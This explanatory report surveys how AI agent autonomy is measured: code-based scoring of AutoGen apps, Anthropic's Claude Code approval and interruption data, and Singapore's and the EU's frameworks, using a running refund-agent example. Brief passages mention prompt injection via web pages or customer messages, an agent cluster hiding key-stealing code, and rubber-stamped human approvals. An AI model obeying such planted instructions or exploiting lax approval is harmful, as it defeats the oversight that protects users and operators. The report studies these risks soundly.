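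### The refund system's four profiles

For the refund system, the criteria suggest the following scores, with the shop as principal. Direct payments count as physical because that is the closest column for an action that can be hard to undo:

| Version | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A.0 or A.5 | E.3 | GC.1 | G.1 |
| 2 | A.3 | E.2 | GC.1 | G.1 |
| 3 | A.2 | E.2 | GC.2 | G.1 |
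| 4 | A.4 | E.3 | GC.3 | G.1 |

Version 1 could be placed at either end of the autonomy scale. It fits A.0 because the shop wrote every step, so it acts only as its principal dictates. It also fits A.5 because it does all its work without oversight. The scale combines independence from the designer with independence from the user, and Version 1 has only the second.

Efficacy is more informative. It separates the two versions that can pay by themselves from the two that need a clerk. Händler's alignment scores did not separate Versions 1 and 4 in this way. Efficacy would also fall if the shop removed the payment tool.

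None of the four dimensions covers topology. A single agent that replaced the team in Version 4 would get the same four scores if it divided complaints into the same subgoals and worked under the same clerk. Yet Srinivasan and colleagues found that a team and a single agent running on the same model could make very different choices about safety.

A profile also doesn't show who chooses the next step. Goal complexity comes closest, because an agent that creates its own subgoals makes some of those choices. But the Waymo car gets GC.4 for managing subgoals such as planning a route and avoiding obstacles, whether its engineers defined those subgoals or the system worked them out. The refund shop could read its agent's procedure in advance if engineers had defined the subgoals, but could only reconstruct it from the log if the agent had worked them out.

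## Scoring ten applications from their code

An assessor who uses Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels has to decide what each one means for the system at hand. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2024) ties its levels to settings in the source code, so an assessor can look most of them up. The assessor doesn't have to run the agent, which saves money and avoids the risk of a dangerous agent doing damage during a test.

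They tried the method on applications built with AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source framework for multi-agent systems. A framework suits this kind of inspection because every application built on it uses the same names for the same settings.

### Five attributes and their settings

The method scores five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Actions and environment describe a system's impact, and the other three describe oversight:

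| Attribute | What the assessor looks for | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | `code_execution_config` | Off | Off, but the instructions tell the agent to execute functions | Not switched off |
| Environment | `use_docker` and `browser_config` | Docker on, no browser | Docker on, with a browser | Docker off |
| Orchestration | A limit on rounds or automatic replies | One at most, or never called | More than one | No limit |
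| Human in the loop | `human_input_mode` | `ALWAYS` | `TERMINATE`, or a mixture | `NEVER` |
| Observability | Logs and displays | A display | Caching, logging or tracing | Nothing similar |

Docker runs software in an isolated container, which limits the damage that code written by a model can do to the rest of the computer.

One setting, `human_input_mode`, determines the human-in-the-loop score. With `ALWAYS`, the agent requests human input after every step, although it may continue after a delay if the developer has set up an automatic reply. According to AutoGen's tutorial, an agent set to `TERMINATE`, the default, requests input only when it meets a stopping condition, and one set to `NEVER` does not request any.

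The settings also affect each other. If a person replies to an agent in `TERMINATE` mode, the count of consecutive automatic replies resets to zero. A limit of ten therefore applies to each stretch between human replies, not to the whole run. Separate scores for orchestration and human input don't show this interaction.

### The pilot

Cihon and colleagues picked ten applications. Five had the most stars, a measure of popularity on GitHub, among projects that depended on AutoGen, and the other five were significant for other reasons. Three researchers scored each application and then settled on these consensus scores:

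| Application | Actions | Environment | Orchestration | Human in the loop | Observability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen Studio | Higher | Higher | Middle | Higher | Middle |
| Composio | Higher | Higher | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Sibyl System | Higher | Higher | Middle | Higher | Middle |
| Dream Team | Higher | Middle | Middle | Higher | Lower |
| GraphRag_Ollama | Middle | Lower | Lower | Lower | Middle |
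| AutoTx | Middle | Middle | Middle | Higher | Middle |
| Letta | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| h2oGPT | Higher | Higher | Middle | Middle | Lower |
| Langflow | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| GPT-Academic | Higher | Higher | Higher | Lower | Middle |

The ten applications have eight different profiles. GPT-Academic has the highest scores for actions, environment and orchestration but asks for human input at every step, while AutoTx never asks for human input but has tighter limits on all three. Some of the applications are platforms, such as AutoGen Studio, on which users build their own agents, and those agents may have quite different scores from the platform's.

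Developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, but Composio consistently overrode the default and ran code outside Docker. Cihon and colleagues conclude that whoever sets a framework's defaults has considerable influence over how much oversight the applications built on it will have.

The paper says that no system received "lower scores on actions and observability", which seems to contradict the table, where five of the ten have the lower score for observability and none has the higher score. The paper's appendix agrees with the table, since it gives lower autonomy to a system with a display. Because greater observability lowers the autonomy score, the paper probably means that no system had low observability. This reading fits its suggestion that open-source projects for developers tend to keep logs.

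### How far the raters agreed

Three people who score at random will sometimes agree. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement among several raters, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

*Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) shows how to calculate observed and chance agreement. For each item, the observed agreement is the share of pairs of raters who gave the same score. Three raters make three pairs, so a unanimous score counts as 1, a two-to-one split as 1/3 and a three-way split as 0. Pₒ is the average of these values over all items. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each level's share of all scores.

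Suppose three raters score 50 items, agree unanimously on 32 and split two to one on the other 18. The observed agreement is (32 + 18/3) / 50 = 0.76. If they use the three levels equally often, the chance agreement is 3 × (1/3)² = 0.33, and

κ = (0.76 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.64

The counts in this example are invented, but the pilot's overall kappa was also 0.64. Values above 0.60 are commonly described as "substantial" agreement, a convention that dates from 1977 and is based on its inventors' opinion rather than evidence.

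Agreement varied considerably by attribute. In the table below, the last column is an estimate, which assumes that the raters used the levels in the same proportions as the consensus scores:

| Attribute | Kappa | Most common level | Estimated raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 0.67 | Middle, 5 of 10 | 80% |
| Human in the loop | 0.65 | Higher, 7 of 10 | 84% |
| Environment | 0.60 | Higher, 7 of 10 | 82% |
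| Observability | 0.47 | Lower and middle, 5 each | 74% |
| Actions | 0.30 | Higher, 8 of 10 | 78% |

Cihon and colleagues attribute the low figure for actions to the many places where a developer can give an agent abilities. The AutoGen setting shows whether the agent may run code, but a developer can also write custom tools or bring in another framework. A rater has to find these additions and judge what they allow. Observability was hard to score because a log that helps a developer may not help the system's user. For environment, the raters struggled to decide whether a confined agent could still reach other systems through their APIs.

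The formula probably also accounts for some of the low figure. Eight of the ten applications got the same score for actions, so raters could often agree by chance. If raters give 80% of their scores to one level and 20% to another, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The observed agreement of 0.76 from the example would then give a kappa of only 0.25.

Farm inspections provide a more extreme case. In *Comparing Agreement Indices to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability* (Torsiello, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), three trained raters classified goats as very thin, normal or very fat. At one alpine pasture, the raters agreed 80% of the time, but kappa was close to zero. Torsiello and colleagues recommend other measures for three raters, such as Gwet's AC₁, which stayed much closer to the raw agreement.

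So the pilot doesn't firmly establish that actions were the hardest attribute to score. By the estimates above, observability was harder. With only ten applications, one rater changing one score could also move the kappa for actions by 0.1 or more.

### What the code leaves out

In AutoGen, one agent can talk to a person while it runs several subagents that never ask for human input. An assessor who searches the code for a human in the loop will find one, even though most of the work goes ahead without review. Cihon and colleagues warn about this arrangement, but they score two examples of it inconsistently. They describe both Dream Team and GraphRag_Ollama as having one subagent that involves a person and others that run without one. According to the appendix, such a mixture should get the middle score, but Dream Team has the higher score and GraphRag_Ollama the lower one. Kappa cannot detect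 this kind of problem because it measures whether raters agree with each other, not whether they followed the rule.

A system can also acquire tools after the assessor has read its code. Many agents now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting them to tools on other servers. Microsoft (2026) advertises that agents built with AutoGen's successor can discover such tools dynamically. An assessor reading the code of such an agent can see that it may look for tools, but not which ones it will find.

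Even without new tools, an agent's behaviour depends on more than its program. *Agents as Software* (2026) notes that prompts, tool descriptions, policies and memory also shape it, and proposes that software should check all of them before an agent runs. A checker could flag contradictory instructions, for instance, or vague rules about when to involve a person. This would extend code inspection to parts of a system that have no simple on-off setting.

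Code inspection cannot show everything about how an application is used. `ALWAYS` guarantees that the software requests input from a person, but not that the person reads the request or is competent to answer it. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a low-effort preliminary check, but prefer their assisted evaluation because code inspection misses how users and agents interact.

### Approval after a click or after several searches

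In discussing the human-in-the-loop attribute, Cihon and colleagues leave open which is more autonomous, an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools or one that needs it after every mouse click. They suggest that the answer may depend on what kinds of action require approval.

The searching agent has more autonomy if autonomy means the share of steps an agent takes alone, but the order may be reversed if it means how much an agent can change without consent. The searches may change nothing, whereas a single click can submit a payment, and approval after the click cannot prevent it.

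An assessor could therefore record both how many steps an agent can take between approvals and the most serious thing it can do in that time. If the clerk in Version 3 of the refund system no longer had to approve lookups, the agent could take up to ten steps without approval, but it still could not send money on its own. If the code lists which tools need approval, an assessor can read both values from it.

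Even harmless-looking searches carry some risk, because web pages can contain instructions meant to manipulate an agent. If the agent follows them, the clerk's last chance to catch the problem is when approving a payment.

### Refund Versions 1 and 3

The refund system does not use AutoGen, so the scores below match its design to the nearest setting:

| Attribute | Version 1 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
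| Actions | Lower: the model cannot run code or call functions | Middle: the model can call eight functions but not run its own code |
| Environment | Lower: no browser or access outside the shop's chosen services | Lower: the same |
| Orchestration | Lower: no loop | Middle: up to ten steps |
| Human in the loop | Higher: nobody reviews anything | Lower: the clerk reviews every tool call |
| Observability | Higher: no log or display | Lower: the clerk sees each request |

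Version 3 scores higher on two attributes and Version 1 on two others, so neither ranks above the other. The profile separates the two meanings of autonomy fairly well. The orchestration score gives some indication of independence from the designer, and the human-in-the-loop score concerns independence from the user.

The impact scores are much less useful. Version 1 has the lowest possible score on both impact attributes, although it pays refunds every night with nobody watching. Its actions score is low because that score depends on what the model can execute, and in Version 1 the developer's own code makes the payment. Removing the payment tool from Version 3 would not change any of its five scores, but it would lower the system's efficacy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. A shop using this method would also need to list what the surrounding code can do.

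### What became of AutoGen

Microsoft introduced Agent Framework in October 2025 to combine AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, another of its frameworks, and released version 1.0 on 3 April 2026. VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern* quotes the company as promising bug fixes and security patches for the older frameworks, but no new features. The *AutoGen* project page now describes the framework as "community managed" and directs new users to Agent Framework.

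AG2, which evolved from AutoGen, still has the `human_input_mode` setting. The setting may not last long, because AG2's developers plan to put their current framework into maintenance mode too and replace it with a new one.

The five attributes can still be used after AutoGen is gone, but an assessor would have to write a new list of settings for each framework and keep it up to date. Even within one framework, a missing setting can mean different things. The default in AutoGen's tutorial is `TERMINATE`, but in AG2 an agent that stands in for the user defaults to `ALWAYS`.

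Agent Framework should make part of the work easier because it lets developers define an agent's instructions, tools and topology in structured text files, which software can read more reliably than ordinary code.

### From ten applications to 177,436 tools

Cihon and colleagues hoped to score every open-source AutoGen application with the help of AI. One of them, Stein, has since automated a related task on a far larger scale. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify 177,436 public MCP tools, based on their documentation, as perception tools (which read data), reasoning tools (which analyse it) or action tools (which change something).

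Human raters who labelled samples without seeing the model's answers agreed with it 81% of the time on this question, with a kappa of 0.7. That is much higher than the 0.30 for actions in the pilot. The categories differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but judging one tool from its description is probably easier than finding everything a whole application can do. The raters agreed with the model less often, 72% of the time with a kappa of only 0.3, on whether a tool gives access to a narrow environment, such as one company's database, or an open one, such as the web.

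Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of servers with tools that can make payments grew from 47 to 1,578 between January 2025 and February 2026. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use because they don't show whether an agent ever called the tool.

The study covers only the impact half of the earlier method. Stein writes that an agent's autonomy depends on how its developer configures it, not on which tools it has. The study also includes a useful scale of payment "autonomy", but this scale describes tools, so it measures action scope. It runs from 0, for no payment functions, to 4, for direct control over payments. Version 3's refund tool would score 3 if it pays through an outside company such as PayPal, and would still score 3 if the shop removed the clerk.

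Stein expects tool counts to become less informative as agents rely more on general tools, such as browsers, and to stop being useful if agents build their own tools as needed.

Other researchers have continued to read source code, though more to describe designs than to score autonomy. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut classifies 13 coding agents and supports each classification with a file path and line number from a fixed version of the code. Anyone can therefore check the evidence, but Rombaut classified the agents alone, so there is no measure of agreement between raters. Rombaut found that 11 of the 13 agents combine several kinds of control loop, which makes it hard to put them in separate classes.

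Rombaut had to leave out Claude Code because Anthropic had not published its source. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which studies eleven coding agents and compares how they handle permissions, includes Claude Code by using a circulating copy of its code. A regulator could hardly depend on such copies, so inspecting the code of commercial products would need the companies' cooperation.

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, instead calculates autonomy from records of who did what during each task. These records can show subagents working without review, but only once the system is running, and code inspection avoids the risk of running it first. The refund shop could read the code before launch and then check the log to see how often the clerk rejects anything.

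## How much autonomy users grant Claude Code

An assessor can learn from code or documentation what users may let an agent do, but needs usage records to find out what they actually let it do. Anthropic keeps such records for Claude Code, its coding agent, and published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions to measure this.

### What each data source can show

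Anthropic can follow a whole Claude Code session and see each approval, question and interruption. But Claude Code is a single product, and people use it overwhelmingly for software engineering.

The other source is the public API, through which other companies' software calls Anthropic's models. It covers thousands of customers in many fields, but Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same session. The researchers therefore examined 998,481 tool calls individually, each with the prompt and conversation that preceded it.

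If the refund shop used Anthropic's API, Versions 3 and 4 would appear in this data as separate tool calls. Versions 1 and 2 would not appear at all, because the shop's own code fetches the orders and makes the payments. Anthropic might also miss the clerk's role in Version 3 if the approvals happened in the shop's software and were not recorded in the text sent to the model.

Claude did most of the classifying, including judging risk, complexity and human involvement. Anthropic checked Claude's answers against internal data where possible, but privacy rules kept the researchers from reading customers' records themselves.

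### Short turns and a long tail

A turn starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Anthropic tracked the longest turns using the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds. This figure rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause. It suggests that users also came to trust the product and gave it more ambitious tasks. The figure declined somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled within about a month. The figure is based on one turn in 1,000, so a change in who uses the product can move it.

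Turn length is also an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A faster model or a group of subagents working in parallel finishes the same job in a shorter turn, while waiting makes a turn longer. *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study of Claude Code in spring 2026 by the analytics company Jellyfish Research, put the 99.9th percentile at 94 minutes, but one of the long runs lasted over three hours because the agent was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish. The median was one minute, the shortest length that the study's formula can produce, so it is compatible with Anthropic's 45 seconds.

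### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

At the time of the February study, Claude Code's default settings required users to approve each action. They could also turn on full automatic approval, and they could interrupt Claude at any time. Both habits became more common with experience:

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20%, among users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
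| Turns that the user interrupts | 5%, among users with around 10 sessions | About 9% |

Counting approvals and interruptions together would mislead an assessor. Suppose a newcomer approves every action and interrupts 5% of turns, while an experienced user approves nothing and interrupts 9%. Claude Code takes about ten actions per prompt, according to a later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Over 100 turns, the newcomer would then intervene 1,005 times and the experienced user 9 times. The experienced user's total is 99% lower, even though they interrupt nearly twice as often. Lassiter and Bent's human intervention rate has this problem because it combines approvals with reversals and corrections. Counting only interruptions would be just as misleading, because the newcomer would seem to supervise less.

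Anthropic interprets the figures as showing that users change strategy with experience. They stop checking each action beforehand and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the averages don't establish that the people who stopped approving are the ones who interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The most experienced are also unusually heavy users. The data on experience covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. These users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

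Users make many interruptions for reasons other than catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone (7%) or wanted to do the next step themselves (7%).

Software suits this style of supervision because developers can test code and undo changes before releasing it. A refund clerk who switched from approving payments to watching for bad ones would have much less time to react, because Version 4 could finish a payment before the clerk reads the log entry.

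### When Claude stops to ask

Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by stopping to consult the user, and it does this more often than users interrupt it. On the most complex tasks, it asks for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. These were the most common reasons for stopping:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
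| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request a missing login or other access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

A session with full automatic approval can still include many such questions, so a record of settings alone would miss them. Anthropic considers the pattern a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The product's planning feature may also explain some of the stops. A better test would compare how similar tasks turned out when Claude asked and when it continued without asking.

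The later study examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. So the answer to "who chooses the next step?" differs between planning and execution, even within one session.

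The number of actions Claude took per prompt varied with who made the decisions. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

Claude also took more actions per prompt when users knew more about the task. It took about five for users it rated as novices and 12 for experts, a difference of 140%. After accounting for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, Anthropic found that actions per prompt rose by only 9% with each step on a five-point scale of expertise. Over four steps, that compounds to about 41%, so much of the raw difference seems to come from what experts work on and which models they use.

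The study left out non-interactive use, in which Claude Code runs without a person in the conversation. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. Users are presumably least involved in these sessions, so the figures for interactive sessions probably understate how independently Claude Code works overall.

### A new default

Most new users no longer start with manual approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several individual and team plans would use "auto mode" from 14 August unless users had chosen another default. In this mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row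 or 20 in a session. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps.

The February figures predate the August change to Claude Code's default. Before then, new users who never opened the settings approved every action, whereas now they may approve none. A future rise in automatic approval could therefore reflect the new default rather than growing trust. Cihon and colleagues found a similar effect in AutoGen, whose defaults shaped the applications built on it.

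Anthropic changed the default partly because users approved 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone does not prove that they were careless, since most commands are routine and deserve approval. Users were willing to refuse when asked about the overall direction, and rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. They also avoided prompts by starting 25% of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed.

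An experiment gives better evidence about users' attention to permission prompts. A research company had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

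The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to justify a change it was making. Still, the decline within sessions is a problem for Version 3 of the refund system. If every complaint needed ten approvals, the clerk would reach 50 prompts after five complaints.

A session in auto mode and a session with all checks bypassed may both have no human approvals, but only in auto mode does something still check the commands. A profile therefore needs to record who or what approves each action, as well as how often.

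### Risk and autonomy on the public API

The API data shows how people use agents outside Claude Code, although software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls. By Claude's estimate, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. About 73% seemed to have a person in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible.

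Anthropic checked the classifications by hand and found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true share of calls with human involvement is probably below 73%. Involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

Counting individual calls also makes irreversible actions look rarer than they are. If Version 3 handles each complaint with nine lookups and one payment, only 10% of its calls are irreversible, but every complaint ends with an irreversible action. Similarly, the 0.8% of API calls that are irreversible, about 8,000 in the sample, could belong to a much larger share of tasks.

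Claude also gave each call separate scores from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. A risk score of 1 means that a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. On the autonomy scale, an agent at the low end follows explicit instructions, and one at the high end operates independently. Anthropic grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. These are five of the groups:

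| What the agent does | Risk | Autonomy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors whether a computer system is working | 1.1 | 8.0 | 9.1 |
| Trades cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| Retrieves patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 | 7.6 |
| Moves reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7.7 |
| Hides code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |

A combined score would be a poor guide because it ranks a harmless system monitor above an agent that moves reactive chemicals, as the last column (not part of the study) shows. With separate scores, a reviewer can look for groups that are high on both, which were rare. Anthropic suspects that many of these groups, probably including the theft of access keys, were security tests rather than real attacks.

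The scores are useful only for comparisons, because Claude assigned them by general judgement, without fixed criteria for each number. The autonomy score also combines independence from the designer with independence from the user. A model that made the same scheduled payment every night might score low because it followed explicit instructions, or high because nobody was present.

### Agents from other providers

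All of this data comes from one provider. *Measuring Agents in Production* covers a wider range of companies, though on a much smaller scale. It combines an online survey with interviews about 20 systems, 14 in full production and six in pilots. Of 306 survey responses, 86 described systems in production or pilots.

Of the deployed agents described by the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% ran fewer than ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Research prototypes ran considerably more steps, so companies seem to reduce autonomy when they put a system into use. The interviewed teams said they limited the number of steps because of unpredictable planning, complex problems and slow responses.

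Teams set the main paths in advance in most systems, and they also restricted what their agents could affect. One agent that investigates software incidents can only read data and write reports for engineers, and another has the same access rights as the employee using it. These limits can make a system safer even if a person rarely intervenes.

The sample is not representative. Respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks, conferences and an online course, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Even with a random sample of 60, the 68% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The study ended in November 2025, and *Measuring Agents in Production* cautions against treating its numbers as fixed estimates of how common each design is.

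The two studies describe different decisions. In the production systems, developers mostly decided in advance how soon a person would step in. Claude Code users make much of that choice themselves and can change it from one task to the next.

### Capability, permission and use

An agent's autonomy can mean what its model can do alone, what its settings permit, or what it does in a given session. Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice.

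Part of the argument compares turn lengths with time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. In February, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Models have kept improving since then, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research and development are rising rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

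But a five-hour horizon refers to the time a skilled person would need, not how long the model runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent five times as fast would finish a five-hour task in one hour. Most of the apparent gap in February would then disappear, because 42 minutes is not far from an hour. Anthropic also says that the two measures are not directly comparable, and that METR's tests involve no human interaction or real consequences.

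Success on benchmark tasks may not carry over to a company's own work either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data like this to argue that forecasts based on METR's horizons greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. The objection weakens any benchmark-based estimate of the overhang. But in March OpenAI's agents had completed only 23% and 13% of these tasks, respectively, so their ability to do real work was also rising quickly.

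According to Anthropic's internal records, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models may explain both changes.

There is clearer evidence that users allow more autonomy than they use. Even newer users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, but only one turn in 1,000 lasted more than about 45 minutes. If all those long turns came from automatically approved sessions, and such sessions made up 20% of all turns, only one in 200 of their turns would be that long. A small correction doesn't need an hour of independent work, so this gap doesn't mean that users are wasting the agent's abilities.

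### One product at several levels

Staufer and colleagues placed Claude Code at levels 1 to 4 on the basis of its documentation. The usage studies explain why a single level would not fit. The sessions below are invented, but each combines settings and behaviour that Anthropic describes, and the last column matches them to Feng and colleagues' roles:

| User and setting | Task | What happens | Closest user role |
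|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer with manual approval | Correct one line | The user approves each command | Approver, but at every step |
| Experienced user who asks for a plan first | Redesign a program | The user rejects the plan and rewrites part of it | Collaborator |
| Experienced user with automatic approval | Redesign a program | Claude stops to ask which approach the user prefers | Consultant |
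| Experienced user with automatic approval | Fix a clearly described fault | Claude finishes without asking anything | Observer |

The two rows for the experienced user with automatic approval have the same model, product and settings, and differ only in the task. The second and third rows have the same task but different settings. Even the role in the last row can change during the session, since the user may interrupt at any time.

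A vendor could describe such a product by its range of levels and its default setting, and report how often users approve, how often they interrupt and how often the agent stops to ask. A buyer could compare these rates with those of its own staff. The rates would vary by task, so the refund shop could learn little from a low interruption rate among professional programmers about how closely its clerk needed to watch.

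## How Singapore's framework and the EU AI Act use these distinctions

Approval and interruption rates describe agents already in use, but regulators have to decide earlier which systems need which precautions. Singapore advises organisations to assess an agent's properties one by one, while duties under the EU AI Act depend mainly on what a system is for.

### Nine factors and no score

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance from IMDA, a Singapore government agency, for organisations that deploy agents. IMDA launched it in January and published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The current text describes best practices that organisations "should consider" and sets no penalties. According to Conventus Law's summary of the January version, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary,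 but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

IMDA separates an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. Action-space means the same as action scope and depends on the agent's tools and permissions. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to act towards a goal. It depends on the agent's instructions and the level of human involvement, so it combines independence from the designer with independence from the user.

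An illustration of four programming agents shows the effect. One has a large action-space but less autonomy, because it needs a person's approval at each step "and/or" must follow a fixed procedure. Versions 1 and 3 of the refund system would both fit this description, if Version 1 counts as an agent, although only Version 3 has a clerk.

IMDA's list of risk factors avoids this problem. The last column applies them to the refund system:

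| Factor | What it affects | Refund system |
|---|---|---|
| Use and tolerance of error | Impact | Mistakes cost money |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Customer histories and photographs |
| Access to external systems | Impact and likelihood | Customers' messages may contain hidden instructions |
| Scope of actions | Impact | In Versions 3 and 4, five tools only read and three act |
| Reversibility | Impact | A paid refund is hard to recover |
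| Autonomy | Likelihood | Version 1 follows written steps, Version 4 does not |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Judging a claim is harder than finding an order number |
| Outside providers | Likelihood | The shop may rent its model from a vendor |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Only Version 4 can have several agents |

In this list, autonomy concerns only whether the agent defines its own workflow or follows a set procedure. The framework treats human involvement later, as a form of oversight. An organisation that works through the whole framework therefore assesses the two kinds of independence separately, even though IMDA uses one word for both.

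IMDA gives the factors no weights or thresholds, so each organisation must set its own. In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, a company that uses an agent for internal IT requests, scored each type of request on the severity of a mistake, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent now handles 60% of requests without an engineer, subject to audits every two weeks. For another 30% it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it does not handle the remaining 10%.

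Some of these judgements are debatable. Dayos classes access requests as fully reversible, but revoking someone's access does not undo what they have already read or copied.

The drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of "agency", which take account of permissions, human oversight and access to data. Agents at higher levels get stricter reviews. Dayos and MSD both examined several properties and reduced them to a single tier, because their staff need to know which procedure to follow. A tier works well for that, as long as the separate assessments stay available to anyone who wants to change the system.

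### When a person should approve

IMDA recommends human approval at significant checkpoints. These can include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users set, such as a maximum purchase price. Its examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments.

This is another reason to drop the approvals for lookups in Version 3 of the refund system. The clerk would then approve only one payment and one message per complaint, which comes to 400 approvals a day instead of up to 2,000. Even that may be too many, since a customer-service agent is of limited use if a person must approve every reply. IMDA's framework would allow the shop to exempt routine messages.

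Having the clerk approve payments also protects the shop more than its customers. If the script in Version 2 wrongly rejected a claim, there would be no payment to approve, so the clerk might never see the case. IMDA advises organisations to give users a human contact for decisions they are unhappy with, but this helps only customers who complain again.

The framework describes four levels of human involvement. It cites Feng and colleagues' five levels but omits the consultant level. In January, IMDA defined the lowest level as one where a person "directs and approves every step". The current version requires the person only to review and approve every action. That fits the clerk in Version 3, who approves every action without directing any, although the level is still called "human operates".

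IMDA suggests checking that approvals remain meaningful by tracking how quickly people respond and how often they reject or change an action. A low rejection rate may mean that people are rubber-stamping, or that the agent rarely proposes a bad action. Claude Code's users approved nearly all permission prompts, which fits either explanation. The shop could tell which is true in its own case by occasionally inserting a fraudulent claim and seeing whether the clerk catches it.

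Singapore may go beyond guidance. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports that the government is strengthening its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that Singapore's financial regulator is developing a system to verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through. Such a check would enforce limits on action scope without having to measure autonomy.

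### The EU AI Act begins with use

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is binding law. Its definition of an AI system covers machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Autonomy here means some independence from human involvement, and the Act does not divide it into levels. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude only systems that depend entirely on manual human operation. All four refund versions would probably qualify as AI systems, including the tightly scripted Version 1, because a language model interprets the messages.

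Most duties under the Act then depend on what the system is used for. The Act prohibits some practices and classes others as high-risk, including many uses in recruitment, credit scoring, education and border control. Refunds for online purchases are not on the high-risk list, so the high-risk rules would apply neither to Version 2, where a clerk approves every payment, nor to Version 4, which pays customers without approval.

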